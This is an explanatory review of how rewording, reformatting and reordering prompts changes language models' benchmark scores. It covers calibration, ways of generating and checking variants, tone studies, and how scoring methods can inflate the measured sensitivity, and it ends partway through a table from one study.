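# Sensitivity of Language Models to Prompt Wording: Measurement, Calibration and Transfer Between Models

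## What prompt sensitivity is

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a language model's answers or test scores when someone rewords, reformats or reorders a prompt without changing what it asks. The prompt is the text a model receives before it writes anything. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a rather extreme example, in which a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The prompt contained two labelled examples, a complaint about a Disney sequel (Negative) and praise for a quiet independent film (Positive), followed by the review to label. The model labelled 88.5% of the test reviews correctly with the complaint first, but only 51.3%, about chance, with the praise first and the rest of the prompt unchanged.

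That model is tiny and old by today's standards, and most rewordings do far less damage. But the effect persists in models newer than GPT-3. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that typing errors and similar changes still lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes how. The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then updates the numbers at each position, using only that token and the ones before it. An output layer uses the numbers at the last position, which by then carry information about the whole prompt,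 to score every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

No step in this procedure first reduces the prompt to its meaning. The labels "Review:" and "Input:" enter the model as different numbers. If two examples are swapped so that the praise comes before the complaint, the model processes the complaint with the praise in context, rather than the praise with the complaint in context.

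Liu and Chu measure the effect of a rewording by the change in the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) of the right answer. If *y* is the right answer and *a* and *b* are two prompts with the same meaning, their measure is |log P(*y* | *b*) − log P(*y* | *a*)|, which is zero when the rewording doesn't change that probability. Suppose the right answer is Positive, and its probability is 0.60 with one wording and 0.45 with another. The log-probability falls by about 0.29, and if Negative is the only alternative, the answer flips. A fall from 0.95 to 0.71 is about as large on this measure but doesn't change the answer, so a rewording can change probabilities a good deal without changing accuracy.

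A few-shot prompt contains solved examples before the question. Zhao and colleagues divide it into a format, a set of examples and an order for those examples. The format is the template, such as "Review:" before the text, "Answer:" before the label, and perhaps a sentence describing the task. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so only its format can vary. When Zhao and colleagues held the format fixed and tried ten sets of four examples in every possible order, the order mattered as much as the choice of examples, and sometimes more. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced much of this variation to a bias towards answers that appear often in the prompt, appear near its end, or are common in the model's training text.

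Researchers turn a model's probabilities into an answer in two ways. One is to compare the probabilities of the label names, the words that stand for the classes, as the next token and choose the most probable. The other is to let the model write a reply and then search the text for a label. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, used both and describe how each can go wrong. Comparing label names always yields an answer, even when the model was about to write something else. For example, if Positive has a probability of 0.0004 and Negative 0.0003, the method records Positive. Searching the text can miss an answer that is there. Pecher and colleagues counted a reply only if it contained exactly one of the labels, so "positive, not negative" counted as no answer. Researchers dispute how much reported sensitivity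 comes from such scoring rules and how much from the models, as the title of *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) suggests.

### The kinds of change

A variant of a prompt asks for the same thing in different words, a different format or a different order. The pairs below are illustrations, and most use the film-review task.

| Kind of change | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Input: Amazing. Sentiment: | Review: Amazing. Answer: |
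| Paraphrase | Is this review positive or negative? | Decide whether this review is positive or negative. |
| Order | Negative example, then positive | Positive example, then negative |
| Typing errors | Is this review positive or negative? | Is this reveiw postive or negative? |
| Tone | Please label this review. | Label this review, and try not to mess it up. |
| Framing | 200 of 600 people are saved | 400 of 600 people die |

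Formats can differ greatly or only slightly. Zhao and colleagues wrote some templates that looked like conversations and others that looked like web pages. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reviews work that changes only separators, capital letters and spacing. The review also covers studies that paraphrase the instruction and more recent ones that vary several things together. Order includes both the order of the examples and the order of the answer options in a multiple-choice question. It may matter less in very long prompts. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites evidence that models become much less sensitive to the order of examples when given hundreds of them, whereas Zhao and colleagues still saw high variance with sixteen examples.

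Adding typing errors to a prompt imitates what people type, up to a point. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) adds more and more stray punctuation to a question about the richest person in the world who didn't finish high school. In another series, it capitalizes more and more letters at random until the entire question is in upper case. A person can read every version, but the changes break tokens familiar to a model into rarer fragments.

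Results on tone conflict. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 questions in five tones and found that GPT-4o scored slightly higher with very rude prompts (84.8%) than with very polite ones (80.8%), a difference equivalent to two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports the opposite tendency across GPT, Gemini and Llama models, with neutral or very polite prompts beating very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and doing worse in five. This evidence is too mixed to justify choosing a tone without testing it on the model and task at hand.

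Framing means describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed result and a gamble in four scenarios, including a disease outbreak that threatens 600 people. Llama 4 Maverick chose the guaranteed result 84% of the time when the text described what that option would save, but 5% of the time when the text described what it would lose. Across the six models, the gap between the two framings ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points. The gaps shrank when the models could first read a couple of information cards about the options, though the cards mostly favoured the safe choice and the prompt format also changed. Chandramouli and Gernand also cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which conversational models responded to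 the framing and reasoning models did not.

Framing, unlike the rest of the table, shifts answers in a predictable direction. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) points out this difference from prompt sensitivity in general, which shows up as inconsistency. Averaging over many paraphrases will smooth out inconsistency, but it won't remove a shift that all the paraphrases share.

### Chance, changed tasks and attacks

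The same prompt, sent twice, can produce two different answers, usually because the software picks each next token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature makes the probability distribution flatter or sharper. Setting it to zero removes the random choice but does not guarantee identical runs, because the hardware performs its arithmetic slightly differently from run to run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) explains that this adds noise to the probabilities themselves.

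Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, show how easily chance variation can be mistaken for an effect of wording. They gave four models 570 multiple-choice questions in seven tones, ten times each. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o at temperature zero scored between 86.84% and 89.12% across the ten runs. The averages for the seven tones fell in a narrower range, from 87.84% to 89.04%. A single run of each tone could therefore have produced almost any ranking, though ten runs were enough to detect a small difference between the averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeated its scores exactly in all ten runs, so run-to-run chance cannot explain why it got 17 more questions right (three percentage points) with the neutral prompt than with the rude one.

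It is less clear whether tone explains the result. Kumar and Dobariya represented each tone by a single opening passage, and the rude one also told the model to give no extra text and to answer immediately, which conflicted with a standing instruction to reason step by step. The rude prompt therefore differed in what it requested as well as in tone. Romanou and colleagues use a sensible test, under which a change preserves the task if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt keeps everything needed to reach it. The rude passage formally meets this test, which suggests that the test is necessary but not sufficient, since an instruction about how to work can change the result even when the correct answer stays the same.

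In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle, using 10 prompts and running each combination 100 times. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and repeated runs of the same prompt accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. With only one run per prompt, the study could not have separated these two sources of variance. But the 36% is not a measure of prompt sensitivity, because several of the prompts changed the request itself. One assigned the model a highly creative persona, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. Only four of the ten were minor alterations of the basic request.

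When prompts are vague, it is hard to say that two of them ask for the same thing. Many sentiment prompts in the literature never state that the task is to judge sentiment, so a model may continue the review instead. Pecher and colleagues found that prompts with a clear instruction and a list of permitted labels often gave steadier results, though some sensitivity remained.

Prompt sensitivity is a separate subject from deliberate attacks, even where the edits look alike. An attacker tries different wordings until one makes the model fail or produce something its developers trained it to refuse, so the result shows the worst case a determined person can find. Studies of prompt sensitivity examine how a model behaves across wordings that ordinary users or testers might choose without that aim. Some research falls in between, such as PromptBench, a benchmark that, in Sadrieh's description,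 uses adversarial changes to simulate users' mistakes. Its score drops are closer to the worst case than to the typical one.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" has two senses in this literature. Zhao and colleagues use it to mean estimating and correcting a model's bias towards particular answers, much like zeroing a weighing scale. For example, a model may lean towards Positive before it has seen a review. They estimate this bias by putting a dummy input such as "N/A" where the review should go, and they call the correction contextual calibration.

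In statistics, calibration is a match between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. In general, P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every *p* between 0 and 1. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent failure of calibration. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open problems in geometric analysis and stated its chance of resolving each. Its average stated chance over the 87 problems that counted was 0.617, but it solved nine, a rate of 0.103. Calibration in this sense involves neither adjusting an instrument nor rewording a prompt.

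The two kinds of calibration can even conflict. Suppose 62% of the reviews in a collection are positive. A model that has no information about a particular review and assigns "Positive" a probability of 62% is well calibrated in the statistical sense, yet contextual calibration would push that probability to 50%. The two are confused partly because Zhao and colleagues borrowed their formula for rescaling probabilities from work on statistical calibration, including that of Guo and colleagues, and used it for another purpose.

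Prompt sensitivity is still related to calibration. If a model reports high confidence in an answer under one wording and gives a different answer under another, its confidence was too high. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) builds on this idea and reports that sampling answers across paraphrases of a question brings confidence closer to accuracy.

### One prompt, one draw

A benchmark score usually comes from one prompt. It is tempting to read it as a property of the model, but it is better to think of it as a sum:

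score = average over all reasonable variants + effect of this wording + chance in this run

The published number gives only the total, and there are many possible prompts. Ten sets of four examples, each in 24 orders and in the 15 formats that Zhao and colleagues used for film reviews, would make 3,600 prompts for a single task, each with its own score. Researchers don't usually draw prompts at random, and an author who tries several and publishes the best result is reporting the top of the range.

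Giving every model the same prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a wording may suit one model better than another, so its effect doesn't cancel out of the difference between their scores. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change of this kind altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This is a serious problem for a leaderboard on which neighbouring models differ by a point or less.

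Prompt sensitivity matters less to a company that runs one fixed prompt in one product. The company needs only that prompt's score and can ignore the other 3,599 scores, at least until it edits the prompt or replaces the model.

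## Choosing which rewordings to test, and how large their effects have been

A model's measured performance on prompts other than the one behind its published score depends on which other prompts the tester writes. Published effects of rewording range from less than one percentage point to almost 88. Some of that range reflects real differences between models and tasks, but much of it comes from how researchers made their variants and whether the rewording changed the question.

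### Making variants

The simplest method is to write variants by hand, as Zhao and colleagues did for their film-review formats. These variants read naturally, but there are rarely more than a dozen or two, and they reflect one team's idea of how people write prompts.

Rules produce far more variants. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a small grammar for prompt formats. A format is a series of fields joined by line breaks or marks such as "||". Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. The rules can swap separators and spacing, put descriptors in capitals or renumber the answer options, but they never replace a word. They also exclude combinations that hardly anyone would type, and if the options get new labels, the instruction changes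 to match. These restrictions nearly guarantee that the meaning stays the same. The drawback is that a grammar produces only the changes someone thought to include.

Other researchers use a language model to do the rewriting. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) took 11,469 questions from two question-answering collections, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and had two small open models write nine rewordings of each, for a total of 114,690 prompts including the originals. The models sometimes changed the meaning despite instructions to keep it, so the output needed filtering.

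Rewording methods can also combine rules with a language model. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, wanted to change the structure of sentences while keeping their words. Their software parsed each sentence to find its subject, verb and object, then used rules to determine which changes were possible. For example, a sentence could become passive only if it had a direct object and its main verb wasn't "have". Llama 3.3 70B then wrote the new sentence.

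### Checking that the meaning survived

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as two pieces of language, from phrases to whole documents, that mean the same even if their wording and structure differ. This definition is hard to apply because shared words are a poor guide to shared meaning. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but have no words in common, while removing only "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning. Context also matters, since "club" can replace "nightclub" only where nobody would think of a sports club.

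Researchers often automate the check with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts that people use in similar ways get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v*, which is *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), equals 1 when they point in the same direction. A variant passes if its similarity to the original is high enough. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) used this kind of score to choose synonyms for medical terms. "Fever" correctly became "pyrexia", but "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, became "stethoscope", the instrument. Alkaeed acknowledges that similarity scores can also miss negation and the stage of a disease, either of which can change what a doctor should do.

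When a rewording changes what a question asks, the results alone don't show whether a wrong answer came from the changed meaning or from the model's sensitivity to wording. Razavi and colleagues illustrate sensitivity with the question "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?", whose answer is Khartoum. The reworded version asked for a "geographical location", and the model's reply, a confluence in Sudan, counted as wrong. The reply is vague, but it answers the new question. Their other example is more convincing. The reworded prompt asked for the name of the actor who played Newman in *Seinfeld*, and the model replied "Jerry Seinfeld co-star", which answers neither version.

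Rewording a prompt can add meaning as well as remove it, so variants have to be checked for both. *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the instruction to generate a headline scored 0.60 and the instruction to generate a *concise* headline scored 0.78. The extra word adds information about the headlines the model has to match. The most direct check is to give a sample of the variants to people who know the subject and haven't seen the originals. If they arrive at the official answers as often as people who read the original wording, the variants are probably sound.

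### Format

FormatSpread, the program that Sclar and colleagues built on their grammar, estimates the spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. Testing 320 formats on each of 1,000 items would require 320,000 answers for a single task, so FormatSpread uses the results so far to choose which formats to test next. After *s* right answers in *n* attempts, it describes a format's true accuracy by a Beta(α + *s*, β + *n* − *s*) distribution, where α and β express the starting assumption. In each round it draws a random value from every format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a few new items, and updates that format's distribution. It soon stops testing formats that do badly, but still occasionally tests those with few results because their distributions remain wide. It uses half of its tests to search for the best format in this way and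 the other half to search for the worst, testing the format with the lowest draw instead.

This procedure, Thompson sampling, estimated the true spread to within one point using 51,200 answers, compared with within four points when the same number of answers was divided equally among the formats.

Sclar and colleagues used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, and they fixed the examples in the prompt and their order so that only the format varied. With ten random formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. With 320 formats, it was 17.1 points for Llama 2 70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, and the largest spreads on any task were 87.6 and 56.2 points respectively. The two models' results aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers ranked answer probabilities for Llama 2 but had to match the written output of GPT-3.5. Testing more formats usually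 widens the spread, even for the same model. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from ten formats to 20 would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks.

The changes behind such numbers can be tiny. In a task with four categories of stereotype, Llama 2 7B scored 4.3% when a colon followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Such cases are exceptions, though. When Sclar and colleagues changed one element of a format at a time, 11% of the changes moved accuracy by five points or more. (The figure was 24% when they matched written output instead of ranking probabilities, so the scoring method alone more than doubled it.)

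The researchers found few patterns that would help a tester guess which changes matter. Separators and numbering styles each had some effect of their own, but capitalization had almost none that held across formats. Improvements also didn't build on each other. When the researchers made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as often as it would if the three formats were in random order. A tester therefore can't find the worst format by adjusting a bad one, and has to sample widely.

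Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are years out of date, so these spreads are best treated as historical results. The search method still works on any model because it needs only the model's answers.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 newer models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and models ranging in size from Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters to Qwen3 with 235 billion. They reworded the test questions, whereas FormatSpread changes only the template around them. In one version of each benchmark they replaced the original words with synonyms, and in another they kept the words but changed the sentence structure.

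The benchmarks were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; 1,000 questions from SQuAD, in which the model finds the answer in a passage from Wikipedia; and AMEGA, in which the model writes answers about 20 clinical cases and another model marks them against medical guidelines. All prompts were zero-shot, and the temperature was zero.

| Benchmark and measure | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, structure | Kendall's τ, synonyms | Kendall's τ, structure |
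|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in % | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the right answer (F1) in % | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA, score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so if there are no ties, a τ of 0.98 means that two or three pairs are in opposite order, and a τ of 0.87 means that about 16 are.

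Scores fell by far the most on MMLU, but the ranking of models there barely changed because 19 of the 23 lost similar amounts, between 7.0 and 10.2 points. On SQuAD, substituting synonyms moved GPT-4.1 nano from eighth place to twelfth. Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards are brittle, which is a fair warning to anyone who chooses a model by its rank. But GPT-4.1 nano's original F1 score was within a point of at least five other models' scores, so a different sample of 1,000 questions might have changed their order just as much.

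The synonyms themselves are a bigger concern, because some replace technical terms with invented ones. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more important to survival than others, and the right answer is "Hierarchy of needs". In the synonym version, the right answer is "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong ones include "Equilibrium regulation" and "Anticipation-benefit". The rewriting model replaced the technical terms despite instructions to preserve them. A psychology student might still pick the right option, but would have to work out what the invented terms meant.

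If such substitutions are common, part of the 7.72 points comes from damage to the questions. The SQuAD results are consistent with this. The rewriting model had to leave the answer in the SQuAD passage unchanged, and synonyms did only slightly more harm than structural changes.

Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop, though they tended to lose less on the other two benchmarks. The MMLU result is partly explained by the fact that a model scoring near chance has little accuracy to lose. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions. As a share of accuracy above 25%, the drop was smaller for Llama 3.3 70B (17%) than for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B (21%).

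### Kinds of paraphrase

Wahle and colleagues reworded the instructions but not the test items. They chose 120 tasks, from sentiment analysis to summarization, with 200 items each, and five open models that were among the best available in May 2024. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 to write 26 variants of each instruction. Each variant contained one kind of change, such as a different verb form, a synonym or a clause in a new position. With the original instructions, this came to 3.24 million combinations of model, prompt and item.

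The median gain was 1.16% and the median loss 0.87%. The paper's abstract gives much larger numbers, including a median gain of 6.7% for Mixtral 8x7B. To calculate these, Wahle and colleagues kept only the paraphrases that scored higher than the original on each item, then took the median of those. Because this method discards every loss, it would produce a gain even if the paraphrases only added random noise. A user couldn't obtain the gain without knowing in advance which paraphrase would score higher on which item.

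No kind of change helped everywhere. Changes to word forms in summarization instructions raised the score of Command R+, the largest of the five models, by 23.6% and lowered that of Llama 3 8B by 16.4%. These effects are somewhat uncertain because Wahle and colleagues scored every task by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. A rewording that makes replies longer or shorter can change this score without making them better or worse.

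Some variants also gave the model more information than the original prompt. One replaced "Determine how people feel about this text" with an instruction to determine whether the sentiment was positive, negative or neutral. The new wording lists the permitted labels, and Pecher and colleagues found that listing the labels makes results more stable on its own.

Wahle and colleagues found almost no relation between how much a variant differs from the original prompt and how well models perform on it, so close variants aren't reliably safer than distant ones. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation between performance and the amount of change in length, word order or vocabulary averaged 0.02. Models also aren't much help in predicting failures. When Razavi and colleagues asked a Llama model whether it could answer each of their prompts, it predicted success nearly every time and was right for less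 than half of the TriviaQA prompts and about 17% of the HotpotQA ones. A classifier trained on past results did better on TriviaQA, at 66%, but that is still too low to replace running the variants.

### Medical questions

Alkaeed measured modest declines when medical questions were reworded, although the abstract describes models that "break down" when the syntax changes. Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted to medical text on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical multiple-choice questions. With the original wording, 98% to 99% of responses were valid. That share fell by 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points with new vocabulary and by 4.6 to 5.8 points with what the paper calls syntactic changes. The medical models were no steadier than the general ones.

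Even these numbers are hard to interpret. A figure such as 99.23% can't be a plain count out of 100, so it is unclear how many questions a drop of three points represents. The paper also uses "valid" sometimes to mean a usable reply and sometimes a correct one. Its most worrying example, in which a reworded case description led a model to change its diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary edema, shows that such changes can happen but not how often they do.

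Alkaeed found syntactic changes more harmful than lexical ones, and Kostić and colleagues found the reverse. The conflict may come mostly from how the studies label changes. Alkaeed's syntactic procedure replaces each medical term with a related one, then optionally rearranges the sentence. A "syntactic" variant in that study can therefore contain substitutions that Kostić and colleagues count as lexical. It helps to read a few variants from each study before comparing results on prompt sensitivity.

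### Tone

The best-known result on tone comes from a test by Dobariya and Kumar, who had ChatGPT's Deep Research feature write 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, history and science, along with the answers. They put polite or rude phrases in front of the questions, such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" or "Hey gofer, figure this out". GPT-4o answered every version ten times. In a follow-up from May 2026, they repeated the test on the same model.

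| Tone | GPT-4o accuracy, 2025 study | GPT-4o accuracy, February 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

In the 2025 experiment, accuracy rose at every step from very polite to very rude prompts, and eight of the ten pairwise differences were statistically significant. In the rerun, the gap between the two extremes shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4, and the neutral prompt had the lowest accuracy. Dobariya and Kumar now attribute the variation mostly to noise, although both extremes beat the neutral prompt in their tests.

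The original significance tests compared ten repeated runs of the same 50 questions. They were a sound way to check whether the difference came from chance variation between runs on those questions, but most readers had a broader question in mind, which was whether rudeness would help on *other* questions. The evidence for that depends on how many questions changed, and a gap of four points amounts to two questions. Suppose rudeness turned two wrong answers into right ones and affected nothing else. If tone made no difference and each change were equally likely to go either way, two changes would go in the same direction half the time. Getting below the usual 5% threshold would take six changes, all in the same direction (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03), or 12 percentage points. A test of this size can therefore reveal a very large effect of tone, but it can't establish one of four points.

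The May study also included 570 MMLU questions and two more tones, flattery and threats. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy varied by only about two points across all seven tones. Tone had a much larger effect on the other two models. GPT-5 nano fell from 82.4% with neutral prompts to 71.2% with threats, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ranged from 73.0% with polite prompts to 60.5% with flattery. For Flash Lite, Dobariya and Kumar compared the tones question by question, which is the right test for generalizing, and found an effect far too large to be chance.

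Most of this effect had disappeared two months later. In the July study, whose prompts told the models to reason step by step, Kumar and Dobariya found that accuracy varied across tones by 0.8 points for GPT-5 nano and 3.0 for Flash Lite. They had also changed the wording of the tones, which could explain some of the difference. But the step-by-step instruction is the more likely cause, because accuracy rose in general, with Flash Lite going from 70.9% to 88.3% on neutral prompts. Perhaps a hostile or flattering opening lowers accuracy mainly when the model has to answer immediately.

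The July study's main claim is that polite prompts cost more because they produce longer replies. Flash Lite's replies averaged 1,222 tokens after the neutral prompt and 2,195 after the polite one. That is an 80% increase, which Kumar and Dobariya report as a 44.3% difference because they divide by the longer length. But the prompts also differed in what they asked for. The neutral one asked for "the single letter" of the correct option, while the polite one asked the model to evaluate the question carefully. Those instructions could explain the difference in length even if tone had no effect.

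In November 2026, six months after the follow-up paper reported a gap of only 0.4 points, *Fortune* still put the 2025 finding in the headline of an article by Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*. The article also quotes Kumar as saying that rude and threatening language produces shorter replies, but one of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote its longest replies in response to threats.

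Other studies don't suggest a simple rule either. Dobariya and Kumar cite a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored 76.5% with the rudest of eight prompts and 75.8% with the politest, with higher and lower scores for prompts of intermediate politeness. According to *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, the best level of politeness in that study also differed between English, Chinese and Japanese.

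### What a sound set of variants contains

A good set of rewordings starts from how people actually write prompts. *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* (Cohen, 2024) describes research at the University of Southern California on habits such as opening with a greeting, asking for the output in a certain format, or offering the model a tip. Logs of real prompts are the best source of rewordings. Without logs, several people can each write the request in their own words. Requests for a particular output format belong in a separate group because they change what the model has to produce.

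A study should test several variants of each kind of change, because the effect of a single rude passage could come from its rudeness or from something else in that passage. The variants should also differ only in the feature under test, so they should ask for the same thing and reveal the same amount about the answer.

The set of rewordings should include the original wording as one variant among others. Benchmark questions often end up in training data, so a model may do unusually well on the exact text it has seen. If so, a drop in score from the original to a paraphrase reflects memory as well as sensitivity to wording. Differences among new paraphrases are less affected. The tester should choose the variants before seeing any scores and report the results for all of them, which prevents the selection that inflated the gains in Wahle and colleagues' abstract. Running one unchanged prompt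 several times shows how much scores vary by chance.

Artificial noise, such as random capitals or stray punctuation, should have its own test set and score. The tester decides how much noise to add, and can produce almost any drop by adding enough. Suppose a model scores 80% on each of eight natural rewordings and 60% on each of two scrambled ones. Pooling all ten gives an average of 76% and a spread of 20 points, which makes the model look fragile even though people who write ordinary prompts would see 80% every time. The remedies also differ, since a spelling corrector run on the prompt may deal with the noise but won't help with an unlucky choice of words.

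Typing errors belong with the natural variants if they occur about as often as in real prompts, and in the noise set if the tester has added more. At realistic rates they may have little effect on capable models. In a 2024 test that Alkaeed cites, GPT-4's score on biomedical questions stayed at 0.84 with three misspelled characters.

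## Scoring answers without exaggerating the effect

Even a well-chosen set of prompt variants gives misleading results if the scoring method is less accurate for some reply formats than for others. Rewording a prompt often changes the format of the reply. A model that answers "C" to one wording may answer "I have chosen option C" to another. If the scorer accepts only a bare letter, measured accuracy falls even though the model still picks the right option, and the drop looks like prompt sensitivity.

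### Why scoring methods miss correct answers

Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of the permitted answers. One of the prompt templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". Suppose the right answer is C. If the model follows the template, its first token will almost certainly be "I", so a scorer that looks for a letter at that point compares very small probabilities for A, B, C and D. "A" may have the highest of these simply because many English sentences start with it, and the scorer then records a wrong answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives a similar example, a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". *My Answer is C* (2024) adds refusals to answer and replies that open with "Sure".

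The probability left for the permitted answers can be extremely small. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed Qwen3-4B a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as a reply. In one case the model first answered the question itself ("A") and gave its forecast ("50") on the next line. At the position where the scorer looked, the five numbers had a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². After being rescaled to add up to one, their probabilities would still have looked like an ordinary forecast.

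A simple check is to add up the probabilities of the permitted answers before rescaling them. Guo and colleagues treat a median total below 0.5 as a warning. They raised the median above 0.5 for all nine models they scored with this prompt by writing the opening words of the model's reply, "Out of 100 such readers, about". This also made the forecasts more useful. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the chance that a question the reader got right had a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong rose from 49%, no better than guessing, to 62%.

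Some evaluations compare the probabilities a model gives to the full text of the options instead of their letters, which favours wording the model has seen often. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one small model on English documents and another on a Spanish translation of them. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, likelihood scoring put the English model 5.3 points ahead. When the models wrote their own answers, both scored about 33%. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens, a common correction for long answers, widened the gap to 8.0 points. Janeiro and colleagues reduced the gaps to less than a point by paraphrasing every option and scoring each one by its most probable version.

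They also report that paraphrasing only the correct option raised accuracy by about eight points. That gain is less informative because the correct option had several chances to get the highest score, while each wrong option had one.

Pattern matching searches the written reply for phrases that usually come before an answer, such as "the answer is". *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists five such patterns and a fallback rule, which takes the first letter after the word "answer" or "correct". These rules read "Answer: B" correctly. But none of the five patterns fits "The correct choice is B", and the fallback rule returns C, the first letter of "choice". A variant that leads the model to prefer the longer sentence would therefore lose marks for correct answers. (In that study the patterns were only a backup for a language model that extracted the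 answers, so such errors probably had little effect.)

Scores based on shared words have a similar weakness. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", one of the two words matches, and the reply gets an F1 score of 0.5.

### How much sensitivity better scoring removes

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues tested whether such errors explain the high sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They used four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice science tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA Diamond. The others were NarrativeQA, which asks about novels and film scripts, the mathematics benchmark MATH, and SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. They used 12 prompt templates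 for each benchmark, and the models always chose the most probable next token.

The researchers scored the answers by conventional rules where these existed, and also with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the judge the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and used it to check whether the reply matched the reference answer.

With likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% (chance level) to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points with likelihood scoring and 0.5 points when the judge scored the answers.

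The ranking of the models also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this by Spearman's correlation, 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*K*(*K*² − 1)), where *K* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, and 0.8 if there are four models and two neighbours swap places. The table shows averages over all pairs of templates.

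| Benchmark | Models ranked | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
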